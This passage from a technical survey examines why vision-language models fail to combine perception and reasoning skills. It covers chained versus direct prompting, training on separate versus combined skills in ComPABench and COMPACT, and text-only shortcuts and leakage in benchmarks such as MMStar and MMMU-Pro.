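| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.7 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.5 | 89.8 | 91.5 | 0.4 |

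LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B more than doubled its score when it read the text first and then solved the problem. But failing to combine the two skills accounted for only 22 of the 81 points it lost when answering directly. About 52 would have been lost even with perfect text, and the other 7 came from misreading.

Llama 3.2 on ARC-Easy is the clearest case of a failure to combine skills. It answered 94.7% of the questions correctly both from the original text and from its own transcripts, so reading errors barely affected its score. But when it had to read and solve the questions in a single step, it answered only 69.2% correctly.

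Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL have smaller gaps, perhaps because they were trained on this combination. Ontalvilla and colleagues found maths problems in images among Molmo's training data, and Qwen's developers mention invoices, forms and tables. A small gap on a familiar task does not show that a model would combine the same skills in an unfamiliar one.

Chaining can also lower scores. On MATH, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77.2 directly and 75.8 when working from its own transcripts. The formulas in MATH are hard to copy out, and the model's transcripts had a word error rate of 29%, compared with 0.6% on GSM8K. Because the second call lacks whatever the first leaves out or gets wrong, the chained score is not an upper limit on what a model that combined the skills well could achieve.

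### Counting, and Molmo's missing gap

The second task was to count objects of one kind in a photograph. In the chained version, the model listed the position of every object of that kind and then counted the entries. Chaining raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over two datasets from 65.9 to 70.5 and the 72B version's from 67.2 to 70.6. It lowered Molmo-72B's average from 61.0 to 59.5 and Molmo-7B's from 58.6 to 24.6.

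Scores on the separate skills suggest that Molmo-7B is not the best of the four at combining them, although the gap alone would make it look that way. Ontalvilla and colleagues could measure the separate skills on one of the datasets, COCO-Count, which they made from 4,952 COCO photographs with known object positions. The table also shows the score predicted by multiplying the two skill scores, which assumes that mistakes in the two skills are unrelated.

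| Model | Finding the objects | Counting list entries | Product of the two | Chained | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 46.8 | 38.1 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 56.6 |
| Molmo-72B | 65.9 | 79.7 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.7 | 99.5 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.8 | 99.9 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 65.2 |

The chained scores are close to the products, so Molmo-7B's low score is what two weak skills would produce. Its direct score is higher than its score on either skill, so it cannot be relying on accurate lists when it answers directly. Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that Molmo's developers trained it directly on counting. The absence of a gap therefore reflects weak component skills and a different way of solving the task.

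This comparison excludes LLaVA and Llama because neither had explicit training in locating objects. However, a model's published training record does not fully predict what it can do. In an appendix, both LLaVA models gained about ten points on COCO-Count from chaining, while Llama 3.2 fell from 60.0 to 29.5.

### Card games

The third task used two card games with 1,000 pictures each. In Sort, the picture shows four cards in ascending order, and the model must identify where a fifth card belongs. In Sum, the model adds up the values of four cards. Spades get five extra points, even-numbered clubs lose two, and red cards count double. The two of clubs, seven of spades, five of hearts and ace of diamonds are therefore worth 0 + 12 + 10 + 2 = 24.

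Llama 3.2 scored 11.3% on Sum when asked directly, which is too low for ordinary mistakes in the two separate skills to explain. It identified the cards fully in 73.2% of cases and got 62.1% of the sums right when it had a correct list. If those figures describe the same pictures, both skills should succeed together at least 73.2 + 62.1 − 100 = 35.3% of the time. When the two steps were chained, the model scored 44.2%, close to the 45.5% expected from multiplying the two rates.

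Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised every card in Sort but placed the new card correctly only 57.6% of the time. Chaining raised this to 74.4%, almost the 75.0% it reached when given a correct list. In Sum, the same model had almost no gap (51.8% and 52.8%). How well a model combines skills can therefore vary, even for the same pair of skills.

The gap is not very informative when a model scores near chance or near 100%. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B scored between 21% and 23% in all three versions of Sort, about the same as random guessing among five positions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 97.7% when tested directly on the two games, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

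### Can instructions or training close the gap?

The direct prompts for the printed problems and the card games already asked for reasoning or an explanation, so the gap on those tasks is not simply the result of answering without reasoning. Ontalvilla and colleagues also tried a more specific prompt that named the skills and their order, such as "First, extract the text content, and then, solve the problem". This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The table shows each model's averages over all the tasks they ran it on.

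| Model | Direct | One prompt naming the steps | Chained | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 16.9 | 28.0 | 33.0 | 69% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 25.8 | 37.0 | 38.8 | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 47.6 | 48.6 | 67.7 | 5% |
| Molmo-7B | 51.1 | 48.5 | 50.2 | No gap |
| Molmo-72B | 73.1 | 75.5 | 77.1 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.9 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 75% |

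The benefit depends heavily on the model. Llama 3.2, which had the largest gap, gained almost nothing. The wording of the prompt also matters. Five versions of the prompt for Sort gave Molmo-7B scores from 26.5 to 51.3, compared with 42.4 for the direct prompt in the same test. Someone also has to know the right steps in advance, which is easy for these tasks but not for an arbitrary question.

Ontalvilla and colleagues also read LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B's answers to 50 maths problems that it got right with the new prompt and wrong without it. Without the prompt, the model tried to solve the problem while processing the picture, and it misread things and reasoned more simply. With the prompt, it copied out the problem first.

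Finally, they trained Llama 3.2 on images of problems paired with solutions written by its text-only version, to teach it to reason from pictures as it already did from text. Training on GSM8K raised its direct score on that set only from 63.6 to 66.9, far short of the chained 81.1. Training on Sum raised its Sum score from 11.3 to 71.9, above the chained 44.2, and its Sort score from 44.6 to 60.6. But training on object counting lowered its Sum score to 1.3.

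These experiments cover only open models, because Ontalvilla and colleagues wanted to know which skills each model had learned in training. Every task also splits into a visual step and then a reasoning step, and the result of the visual step fits into a few words. The example of the girl at the board is harder to divide, because the model has to choose the right child before it can identify which writing to copy. For a question about whether two people in a photograph are getting on well, it is unclear what a complete report of the image would contain.

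### Is it a failure to see or a failure to combine?

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made almost the same comparison but drew a different conclusion. The model had to solve abstract puzzles by inferring a rule from a few example pictures. In one version, it first described each picture separately, then received its descriptions along with the pictures and solved the puzzle. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8.1% to 20.1% on Mini-ARC, a set of small coloured grids, and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, which uses line drawings.

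Ontalvilla and colleagues would count such gains as evidence that the model combines skills poorly. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains entirely to better perception, and their review of the answers gives this view some support. In 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, failures that began with a perception error fell from 39 to 24 when GPT-4o described the pictures first. Failures that began with a reasoning error rose from 5 to 13, presumably because the model now perceived some puzzles correctly but then reasoned about them incorrectly.

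The two accounts are compatible. GPT-4o wrote the better descriptions itself, so it evidently could see more than it used when answering directly. A perception error in a direct answer can therefore mean that the model didn't apply its visual skill properly while solving the puzzle, which calls for a different remedy than an inability to see the detail at all. On ACRE, another puzzle set, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 22.0% to 34.5% with its own descriptions but to 82.5% with GPT-4o's, so most of its errors came from weak vision.

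*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) describes another way a model can fail to use a skill it has. When seven multimodal models received text as an image, they wrote much shorter answers and skipped step-by-step calculations. The paper identifies this missing reasoning as the major cause of their lower scores, ahead of misreading or missing knowledge. This fits what Ontalvilla and colleagues saw in LLaVA's maths answers.

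### Longer chains of visual conditions

Everyday tasks on a computer often involve more than two steps. For example, a user might want a model to click a button only if several things on the screen are as expected. *MM-CondChain* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba and Zhejiang University, tests longer chains of steps. Each item gives the model a series of conditions about a picture. If a condition holds, the model goes on to the next one. If it doesn't, the model stops and answers a question attached to that condition. If every condition holds, the model answers a final question. All the questions are multiple-choice.

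A team of software agents, all running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the items one layer at a time:

1. An agent picks an object and lists facts about it in a fixed format, such as colour: red and position: left for a car parked to the left of a truck.
2. It writes a condition as a short piece of code (colour is red and position is left) and a slightly altered false version (colour is blue and position is left).
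3. A program runs both on the list of facts. The first must come out true and the second false.
4. Another agent translates the code into ordinary language, and a verifier checks the wording.
5. A planner decides whether to add a layer, stop, or go back and discard a layer that keeps failing the checks.

The system then turns each chain into a pair of items. In one, every condition is true, so the correct path leads to the end. In the other, a condition before the last one is false, so the model should stop there. The system also rewrites descriptions that would give away an answer. For example, if the model has to check whether a car is red, the instruction must not call it "the red car".

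The code guarantees that the logic is consistent with the listed facts, but it cannot check whether those facts are true. For ordinary photographs, Gemini 3 Pro both extracted the facts and checked them against the picture. If it misjudged a colour both times, the answer marked correct is wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro is more likely than other models to choose it. The risk is lower for charts and screen recordings because their facts draw on existing annotations.

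The benchmark has 975 such pairs. Its main score, Path F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two kinds of path, so a model can't do well by always continuing. On photographs, GPT-4o was right on 83.9% of the all-true paths and 12.8% of the others, which gives it a Path F1 of 22.2. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average across photographs, charts and screen recordings, at 53.3, followed by GPT-5 at 50.3.

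Three models also did the photograph tasks with different maximum numbers of layers:

| Model | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.7 | 53.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 61.5 | 52.6 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.4 | 27.7 | 22.2 |

Scores should fall as layers of conditions are added, even if a model handles every layer equally well. *MM-CondChain* nevertheless takes the decline as evidence that following several layers is a fundamental difficulty for these models. If Gemini 3 Flash's 70.7 came from two independent layers, its success rate per layer would be about 84%, and its score on six layers would be 0.84⁶, or about 35%. It scored 47.2 on six layers. The comparison is rough because Path F1 is not a simple success rate, many chains end early, and guessing sometimes works. But the decline does not require a separate failure to combine conditions. To find such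 a failure, researchers would have to ask about each condition separately, using the same pictures, and compare the results with the score for the whole chain.

GPT-4o's weakness on false conditions is harder to explain as an accumulation of small errors. Paths with a false condition are shorter, so they should be easier if the model checked true and false conditions equally well. GPT-4o seems to have assumed that conditions were true. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern on photographs, scoring 38.9% on all-true paths and 55.3% on paths with a false condition.

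### What does explicit reasoning repair?

Writing out the steps helps a model mainly with the textual part of a task. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers on 12 kinds of visual tasks, using 14 models not specially trained for long reasoning. With chain-of-thought answers, average performance improved by 6.1% in maths, 4.9% in tasks with several images and 2.9% in science, but fell by 4.8% in counting, 4.6% in locating objects and 3.3% in questions that need outside knowledge.

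Jin and colleagues split maths and logic problems into smaller questions. Some required interpreting the picture, such as judging whether two triangles are similar, while others needed only the text. Models did about 20% worse on the visual questions, and accuracy on these was more closely related to success on the full problems than accuracy on the text-only ones. Jin and colleagues also tracked how often models with special reasoning training rechecked their own work. Checks of the argument were most frequent in the middle of an answer, while checks of the picture became steadily rarer as the answer went on.

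A model's long chain of reasoning can depend on an early mistake that it never revisits. *HopChain* (2026) found that perception errors were the most common failures in long visual reasoning, and that later steps could still look coherent. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) used medical images to test how reasoning depends on perception, giving models a box around the relevant region and an expert's description. Both aids improved step-by-step answers, while incorrect boxes and descriptions made them much worse. Even with the correct aids, one medical model, Hulu-Med-7B, did worse when it reasoned step by step than when it answered directly.

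In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026), separate calls again improved accuracy more than a single prompt did. The model sees one picture of an invented creature that belongs to a category and several of creatures that do not. It must identify the feature that defines the category and then classify new pictures. This takes three steps: list the creature's features, cross out those that the non-members share, and apply what is left to the new pictures. Across six open models, asking for this kind of reasoning in one answer changed accuracy by between −3 and +4 percentage points, while three separate calls raised it by 4 to 14 points.

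The main cause of the remaining errors depended on the model. InternVL3.5-38B improved from 68.1% to 95.9% when it was given a correct list of every picture's features instead of its own, so its errors had come mainly from failing to recognize the features. With the same help, Qwen3-VL-32B improved only from 71.4% to 77.7% and still made many reasoning errors. On photographs of newly described species, the three-call method lowered InternVL3.5-38B's average from 84.7% to 82.9%. The largest drop was among closely related species, which often differ only in small details.

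### The same test on stronger models

*Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati et al., 2026) reports a similar comparison that included a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model answered physics and geometry problems from the diagram, from its own description of the diagram, and from a person's description.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Diagram | Own description | Human description |
|---|---|---|---|
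| Physics | 44.0 | 55.9 | 62.1 |
| Geometry | 65.0 | 71.4 | 67.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had a skill composition gap of 11.9 points in physics and 6.4 in geometry, although all the prompts asked for step-by-step solutions. In geometry it did better with its own description than with the human one, so scores with human descriptions do not reliably show the best a model can do. The four open models that Jaiswal and colleagues tested alongside it lost 2 to 4 points in geometry with their own descriptions but gained 7 to 21 with human ones. The models' own descriptions evidently omitted or distorted important details, which would hide any skill composition gap.

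For newer models, most of the evidence compares scores on text with scores on the same text in an image. These are the oracle and direct scores. Without the chained score, the difference between them mixes misreading with poor combination. It does give a rough upper limit for the gap caused by poor combination, because a model will rarely do better with its own transcript than with the correct text. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 1.6 points when the text became an image, while GPT-5.2 lost 11.7. *VisTIRA* (2026) reports a drop from 79.9% to 73.9% for GPT-5 on maths problems.

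*VISTA-Bench* found that Ovis2.5-9B, a smaller open model, lost 1.0 point on perception questions but 9.4 on reasoning and 15.7 on knowledge. Misreading alone would probably not produce this pattern, because if the model could read the perception questions, it could probably read most of the others. The larger losses came when it had to do more with what it had read.

*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with photographs of what they named. Scores fell by an average of 13.5 points with one photograph and about 20 with several. They fell much less when the images showed the words themselves, so most of the loss came from recognising the objects. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest loss, at 4.2%.

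Ogata and colleagues tested two of the strongest models of late 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon, but left out the three-call method and the correct feature lists because of the cost. With a plain prompt, the models scored 71.4% and 74.8%. When the prompt added that a single shape, texture or pattern defines the category, they scored 88.6% and 90.4%. This hint removes a real ambiguity, so the large gain may not come entirely from ability the models had but weren't using. Without the hint, a category might require both a cat's shape and stripes, so a model that rejects a cat without stripes has not necessarily reasoned badly.

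## Does training on separate skills teach a model to combine them?

Testing a finished model doesn't show how it was trained. Molmo, for example, counts objects well without listing them first, perhaps because its developers trained it directly on counting. To find out whether a model can combine skills it was only trained on separately, researchers have to control its training. Two projects from 2025 did this with small open models.

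### Areas and positions

*Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ComPABench, a benchmark built from computer-drawn pictures of two to six coloured shapes. In one task, the model has to calculate areas from dimensions printed on the shapes. In another, the shapes are on a grid, and the model has to give the position of the one closest to a given target. Distance is the number of steps along rows and columns, so shapes at (2, 4) and (5, 3) are 3 + 1 = 4 steps apart.

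In the combined task, the model must find the total area of the target and its nearest neighbour. If the target is a square with sides of 6, and the nearest shape is a right triangle with short sides of 4 and 5, the answer is 36 + 10 = 46. Each task also has a version that describes the shapes in words.

Li and colleagues trained the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B) on 4,000 examples of each separate task and none of the combined one. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions word by word, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight solutions of its own to each question, and training made the ones that earned a higher reward more likely. The reward depended on the final answer and the required format.

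The table gives the percentage of 500 combined questions that each model answered correctly. Each model had trained on the type of input it was tested on, either text or images.

| Training on the separate skills | Text, 3B | Text, 7B | Images, 3B | Images, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 46.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| Supervised | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement | 93.0 | 81.2 | 17.4 | 31.2 |

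In text, the result depended almost entirely on the training method. After supervised training, the two models scored 99.2% and 99.8% on positions but failed nearly every question that also involved areas. After reinforcement learning, they could mostly do the combined task without having been trained on it.

Li and colleagues describe the supervised result as catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an ability the model had before training. The models may have learned two fixed routines and applied one of them regardless of the question. Some tests with altered questions fit this explanation. When the question asked for the largest area instead of the total, the supervised image models scored below 2%, while the models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 95%. But the supervised 3B model scored 74.2% when asked for the farthest shape instead of the nearest, so it had not learned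 every routine that rigidly.

On images, even the best score in the table may owe little to combining skills. In a picture with two shapes, the target has only one possible neighbour. If pictures with two, three, four, five and six shapes are equally common, a model that calculates areas perfectly but picks the neighbour at random will be right in

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5 ≈ 46%

of cases. The 7B model got 74.6% of the separate area questions right after reinforcement learning. At that accuracy, picking at random would give it about 34%, slightly more than the 31.2% it scored. The text scores of 93.0% and 81.2% are far above this level, though those of the untrained models are not.

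Skills learned from text also transferred poorly to images. The 7B model that scored 99.8% on positions in text scored 4.2% when the same kind of question came as an image. Reinforcement learning on text raised this only to 5.2%, barely above the score before any training. These models probably lacked the visual skill the task needed, so the result is weak evidence about whether they could have combined it with the skill they learned from text. Training on text did help as preparation for training on images. The 3B model reached 64.4% on positions in images when it was trained on text before reinforcement learning on images, compared with 49.6% without the text training.

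### Describing the picture and rewarding the steps

Li and colleagues then changed the reinforcement learning in two ways. They required the model to describe the picture in words before reasoning about it, and they rewarded correct intermediate results, such as a shape's area or a distance, as well as the final answer. With both changes, the score on combined image questions rose from 17.4% to 28.6% for the 3B model and from 31.2% to 52.8% for the 7B model. They also tested each change separately on the 7B model:

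| Reinforcement learning on images, 7B | Areas | Positions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 74.6 | 83.2 | 31.2 |
| With description | 87.4 | 84.6 | 28.0 |
| With step rewards | 76.0 | 85.8 | 39.6 |
| With both | 73.8 | 88.4 | 52.8 |

Describing the picture improved both separate skills but not the combination. The combined score fell from 31.2% to 28.0%, which could be due to chance with 500 questions. Even so, a developer choosing among these four models by average score on the separate skills would have picked the one with the lowest combined score.

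Ordinary mistakes in the two skills can't easily explain that model's result. If it gets 87.4% of areas and 84.6% of positions right, it should get both right at least 87.4 + 84.6 − 100 = 72% of the time. Li and colleagues describe the area task in one place as adding up the areas of several shapes and in another as finding the area of one. If the task used only one shape, the combined task needs two correct areas and the minimum falls to about 59%, still twice the actual score. Some doubt remains because the pictures for the combined task can be almost twice as wide and may be harder to read.

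Starting with supervised training, by contrast, left the models almost unable to combine the skills. Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for the first half of the training steps and reinforcement learning for the second. This improved the separate skills, but the combined score was 2.6% for the 3B model and 1.0% for the 7B model. They suggest that the worked solutions used in fine-tuning had fixed the models' habits too firmly for reinforcement learning to change them.

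The version with both changes also scored 52.8% on an altered combined task, which asks for the area of the target or the farthest shape, whichever is larger. A model that always gave the target's area could be right about half the time, so this score is less impressive than it looks. Step rewards are also hard to use outside such artificial tasks. A program can easily check the area of a drawn triangle, but not the intermediate steps in explaining a joke.

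### Training on the combinations themselves

Instead of hoping that separate skills will combine, developers can include combinations in the training data. Wu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *COMPACT*, a project by Princeton University and Meta, proposed a method for generating such data. They define ten visual skills in three groups:

- **Attributes:** colour and shape.
- **Recognition:** objects, actions, text, counting and the overall layout of a scene.
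- **Relations:** the positions of objects relative to each other, interactions between objects and the type of setting.

They call the number of these skills that a question needs its compositional complexity, *k*. By their first estimate, about 90% of the questions in LLaVA-1.5's training set of 665,000 examples need two skills or fewer. To produce a more even mix, they used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in three steps:

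1. For each picture, a program draws one, two or three skills at random.
2. Gemini writes a question that needs exactly those skills and has a very short answer. It may not simply join two questions, as in "What color is the car, and where is it located?"
3. Gemini checks which skills the question really needs. The system discards questions that don't match, along with near-duplicates and those with uninformative answers.

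In a test of this process, the filters removed about 21% of the questions. Mismatched skills caused two-thirds of the rejections among three-skill questions but none among one-skill questions. Wu and colleagues limited each question to three skills because the generator became less reliable as they requested more.

They then trained a 7B LLaVA model that had not yet learned to follow instructions about images, using 32,000 new examples and 33,000 from the original set. The model needed the original examples to learn how to answer. In a smaller experiment without them, it reached 74.7% of the original LLaVA's performance, and adding 1% of the original set raised this to 96.6%.

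| Benchmark | All 665,000 original examples | 65,000 original examples at random | COMPACT, 65,000 | COMPACT relative to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 20.8 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 114% |
| MM-Vet | 29.2 | 30.5 | 31.7 | 109% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus (charts, maps, websites) | 41.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 103% |
| MMStar (perception, reasoning, science, maths) | 35.1 | 34.1 | 36.1 | 103% |
| TextVQA | 47.0 | 42.9 | 44.4 | 94% |
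| LLaVA-W (conversational requests) | 68.5 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 94% |
| MME | 1478.5 | 1327.7 | 1379.9 | 93% |
| CV-Bench (positions, counts, depth) | 60.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 91% |

Across the eight benchmarks, COMPACT's scores averaged 100.18% of the full training set's with a tenth of the examples, while a random sample of the same size averaged 95.4%. But COMPACT did better than the full set on four benchmarks and worse on the other four, and without InfoVQA its average would be about 98%. Combining visual skills also didn't replace knowledge on OK-VQA, where questions need outside facts. COMPACT scored 50.0% there, close to the random sample's 49.3% and well below the full set's 58.0%.

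The gain on MM-Vet is hard to attribute to the new questions. It is 2.5 points, equivalent to between five and six of the 218 questions, and training on the random sample produced about half of it. On their conference poster, Wu and colleagues report a score of 33.5 for EL2N, a method that only selects from existing examples, compared with 31.7 for COMPACT. Scores also vary between runs. Two models that apparently had the same training, with 16,000 new examples, scored 30.8 and 32.6.

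### Five questions out of 17

The first version of *COMPACT* reported much larger gains on the questions that need the most skills. On questions with *k* = 4, a model trained on all 665,000 examples scored 32.5 on MM-Vet and 35.3 on MMStar, while the model trained with COMPACT scored 57.5 and 64.7. On MM-Vet questions with *k* = 5, the scores were 0 and 20. Since no generated question had combined more than three skills, Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model could generalise to more complex combinations.

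The MMStar scores exactly match 6 and then 11 correct answers out of 17, and the reported improvement of 83.3% equals 11/6 − 1. Scores of 12 and 22 out of 34 would give the same percentages. If there were 17 questions, the 29-point gain means five more correct answers.

The standard error of that difference is about 16 points if the two scores are independent. Because both models answered the same questions, it is better to look at the answers that changed. The evidence is strongest if COMPACT kept all six of the original model's correct answers and added five. Even then, if each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would go the same way about once in 16 times. If COMPACT lost some of the six, the evidence is weaker. The MM-Vet groups are probably small too, since they come from only 218 questions.

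The abstract of the version published at the ICLR conference, *Visual Compositional Tuning* (2026), no longer includes these gains. It instead reports overall improvements of 8.6% on MM-Vet and 2.9% on MMStar. The project page for *COMPACT* still has the larger figures.

Two other experiments provide better evidence that combinations matter, because they keep the number of examples and the question generator the same. In the first, Wu and colleagues generated 16,000 examples in which simple questions were as common as in LLaVA's original set. A model trained on them reached 96.6% of the original model's performance, compared with 98.8% for a model trained on an even mix of one-, two- and three-skill questions. A model trained on a random sample of the original examples reached 96.3%, so most of the even mix's advantage over that sample came from its larger share of complex questions.

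In the second, they compared training on one-skill questions with training on the full mix and broke down the MMStar results by *k*. The mix changed the score by −0.5% on one-skill questions, +3.6% on two-skill questions, +22.7% on three-skill questions and +33.5% on four-skill questions. These are relative changes, and the last may again amount to two or three answers. Still, the gain grows with the number of skills, as one would expect if practice on single skills prepares a model poorly for combining them.

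### Does a higher skill count mean a harder question?

Wu and colleagues used TextVQA to check whether *k* measures difficulty, since nearly every question in it involves reading and the answers have the same format. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 46.4% on questions that needed only reading, 45.6% on those that also needed one other skill and 39.8% on those that needed two others. The score fell with each added skill, but the first lowered it by less than a point, and only 2.2% of the questions needed three skills.

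The count also depends heavily on how a benchmark defines skills. In COMPACT, a question about the colour of a hat on someone at the front left of a picture has a *k* of 3, for colour, object recognition and spatial relationship. It would have two skills in MM-Vet, which includes colour in recognition. A question about the position of a red rug in a living room has a *k* of 4 in COMPACT, while comparing the number of metal cars to the left of a tiny matte bus with the number of tiny cyan buses has a *k* of only 5, although it takes far more work. "Describe this photo in detail" has the maximum *k* of 10, but even a weak model can produce a partly correct answer.

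Estimates for the same data have shifted too. The first version of *COMPACT* put the average for LLaVA's training set at about 1.5 skills per question, with about 90% of examples needing two skills or fewer. The later poster puts these figures at 1.95 and 77%. According to the poster, COMPACT's own examples average 2.89 skills, more than the 2 that an equal mix of one-, two- and three-skill questions would give. One likely reason is that the questions Gemini wrote often required object recognition in addition to the skills they were meant to test. For instance, COMPACT gives "What color is the car?" as an example of a colour question, but a model must also find the car to answer it.

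The number of skills is therefore useful for varying the mix of questions within one dataset, where the same labelling rules apply. It is a poor way to compare the difficulty of two benchmarks. A model's drop in score from *k* = 2 to *k* = 4 also does not measure its skill composition gap, because the two sets of questions differ.

### Later results

Studies of text-only models have since found that training on each skill separately is often not enough. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested a 1.5B model on questions that combine facts memorised in training with facts supplied in the prompt. After supervised training on each skill, the model scored far below one trained directly on the combination, which reached 90.3% on familiar types of question. Reinforcement learning worked well on new types only when the model already had both skills.

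*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) similarly found that supervised examples combining two or three skills prepared a model better for unfamiliar tasks than single-skill examples did, even when the task needed only one skill. Models did best on new combinations when reinforcement learning used different combinations from supervised training. Supervised training before reinforcement learning is therefore not always as harmful as it was in ComPABench. The content of the examples seems to matter as well as the method.

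Reinforcement learning has also shown an advantage in at least one other setting. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports improvements on several text benchmarks, especially for complex combinations. One of its examples is an instruction such as "jump twice and turn left", whose parts appeared in the model's training separately but not together.

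Robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions have the same difficulty. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) found that models often performed well on the combinations of movements in their training demonstrations but struggled with new combinations, even when the demonstrations had included every movement involved. Training the models to represent a skill similarly each time it occurred improved their success on new combinations.

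It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest models. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026) still described it as unclear whether language models can combine learned skills when tested. Model size had no consistent effect in ComPABench. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model did better than the 3B model on combined image questions but worse on the text versions.

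At least for small models, good scores on separate skills cannot replace a test of the skills combined. That test also has to include combinations the model has not practised, or it may only measure how well the model learned a familiar task. This is becoming harder to ensure because training examples can be made quickly and cheaply. Wu and colleagues generated their 32,000 in about two hours for $86.50.

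## Can the questions be answered without looking at the image?

A model without a general ability to combine skills can still score well if it has practiced familiar combinations, or if it can guess the answers without looking at the image. MM-Vet labels "What is to the right of the shampoo?" as a test of OCR and spatial awareness. The reference answer is "conditioner", which is easy to guess because the two products are often shelved together. A model that guesses it gets full marks for both skills without reading a label or comparing two positions.

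To find out how often a model can answer correctly without seeing the image, researchers ask it the questions without the images. The share it gets right is its text-only accuracy. This figure means little unless it is compared with the score for random guessing, which is about 25% when every question has four options.

### Two shortcuts and a leak

Some benchmark questions can be answered from their wording alone, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Others can be answered from what the language model learned in training, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" Both examples come from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which proposes changing the Nebraska question to ask for the capital of the area highlighted in the image. The model would then have to identify the state on the map before recalling its capital.

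Answer options can combine the two shortcuts. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a question from the exam benchmark MMMU that asks for the labels of five stages in a drawing of a virus infecting a bacterium. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, replied that it could not see the image but correctly chose the option that listed the stages in their biological order.

The question and its answer may also have appeared in the model's training data. This also raises text-only accuracy, and the score alone doesn't show whether the model memorized the answer or inferred it from the text.

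### MMStar: gain and leakage

A 2024 paper tested 22 language models on six image benchmarks, giving them only the text of the questions. Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU, where random guessing gets 22.1%. For 57.2% of the items in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, at least six of eight large language models answered correctly.

The paper proposes two measures for a multimodal model on a given benchmark:

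gain = score with images − score without images

leakage = max(0, score without images − score of the underlying language model)

GPT-4V scored 53.6 on MMMU with images and 45.1 without them, so its gain from the images was 8.5 points, less than a sixth of its score. Its presumed language model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 41.2. GPT-4V's leakage, the difference between its score without images and GPT-4 Turbo's score, was therefore 3.9 points.

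Leakage is meant to detect test items that appeared in the multimodal training data, but other factors also affect it. Training on pictures teaches a model what pictures usually show, which improves its guesses about questions it has never seen. Refusals have an even larger effect. On SEED-Bench, GPT-4V's leakage was 18.3 points because GPT-4 Turbo scored only 10.1, far below the 24.3 expected from random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo had probably declined to answer many questions about pictures it did not have. When the prompt included two solved examples, which make refusals rarer, it scored 26.8, and using that score reduces the leakage to 1.6 points.

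Gains are also hard to compare between benchmarks. They averaged 50.1 points on MMBench and 5.8 on MMMU, but part of that difference arises because MMBench repeats its questions, so guessing scores almost nothing.

To build MMStar, a benchmark without the shortcuts, the researchers started with 22,401 items from the six benchmarks and kept the 11,607 that at most two of eight language models could answer. Three experts then selected 1,500 that need the image, 250 for each of six broad abilities. None of the 22 text-only models scored above 26.4% on MMStar, compared with 24.6% for random guessing, while GPT-4V reached 57.1% with high-detail images.

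MMStar's filter against questions that can be answered without the image may no longer work. In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that 20 newer open models scored between 36.5% and 55.8% on MMStar without images. The items have been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on them. But the study's no-image scores call for caution, because one of them conflicts with earlier work. POPE asks whether a given object is in a photograph, and in the 2026 study Cambrian-34B apparently answered 84.2% of its questions correctly without the photographs. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) found that Cambrian models scored close to chance when each POPE photograph was replaced with an unrelated one. Until someone explains this conflict,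 the high MMStar scores are weak evidence that the filter has failed.

### MMMU-Pro's three changes

Yue and colleagues revised MMMU later in 2024:

1. **Text-only filter.** Four open language models tried each question ten times without the image. The researchers excluded every question that at least three of the four got right more than half the time, then drew 1,800 from the rest, 60 for each subject.
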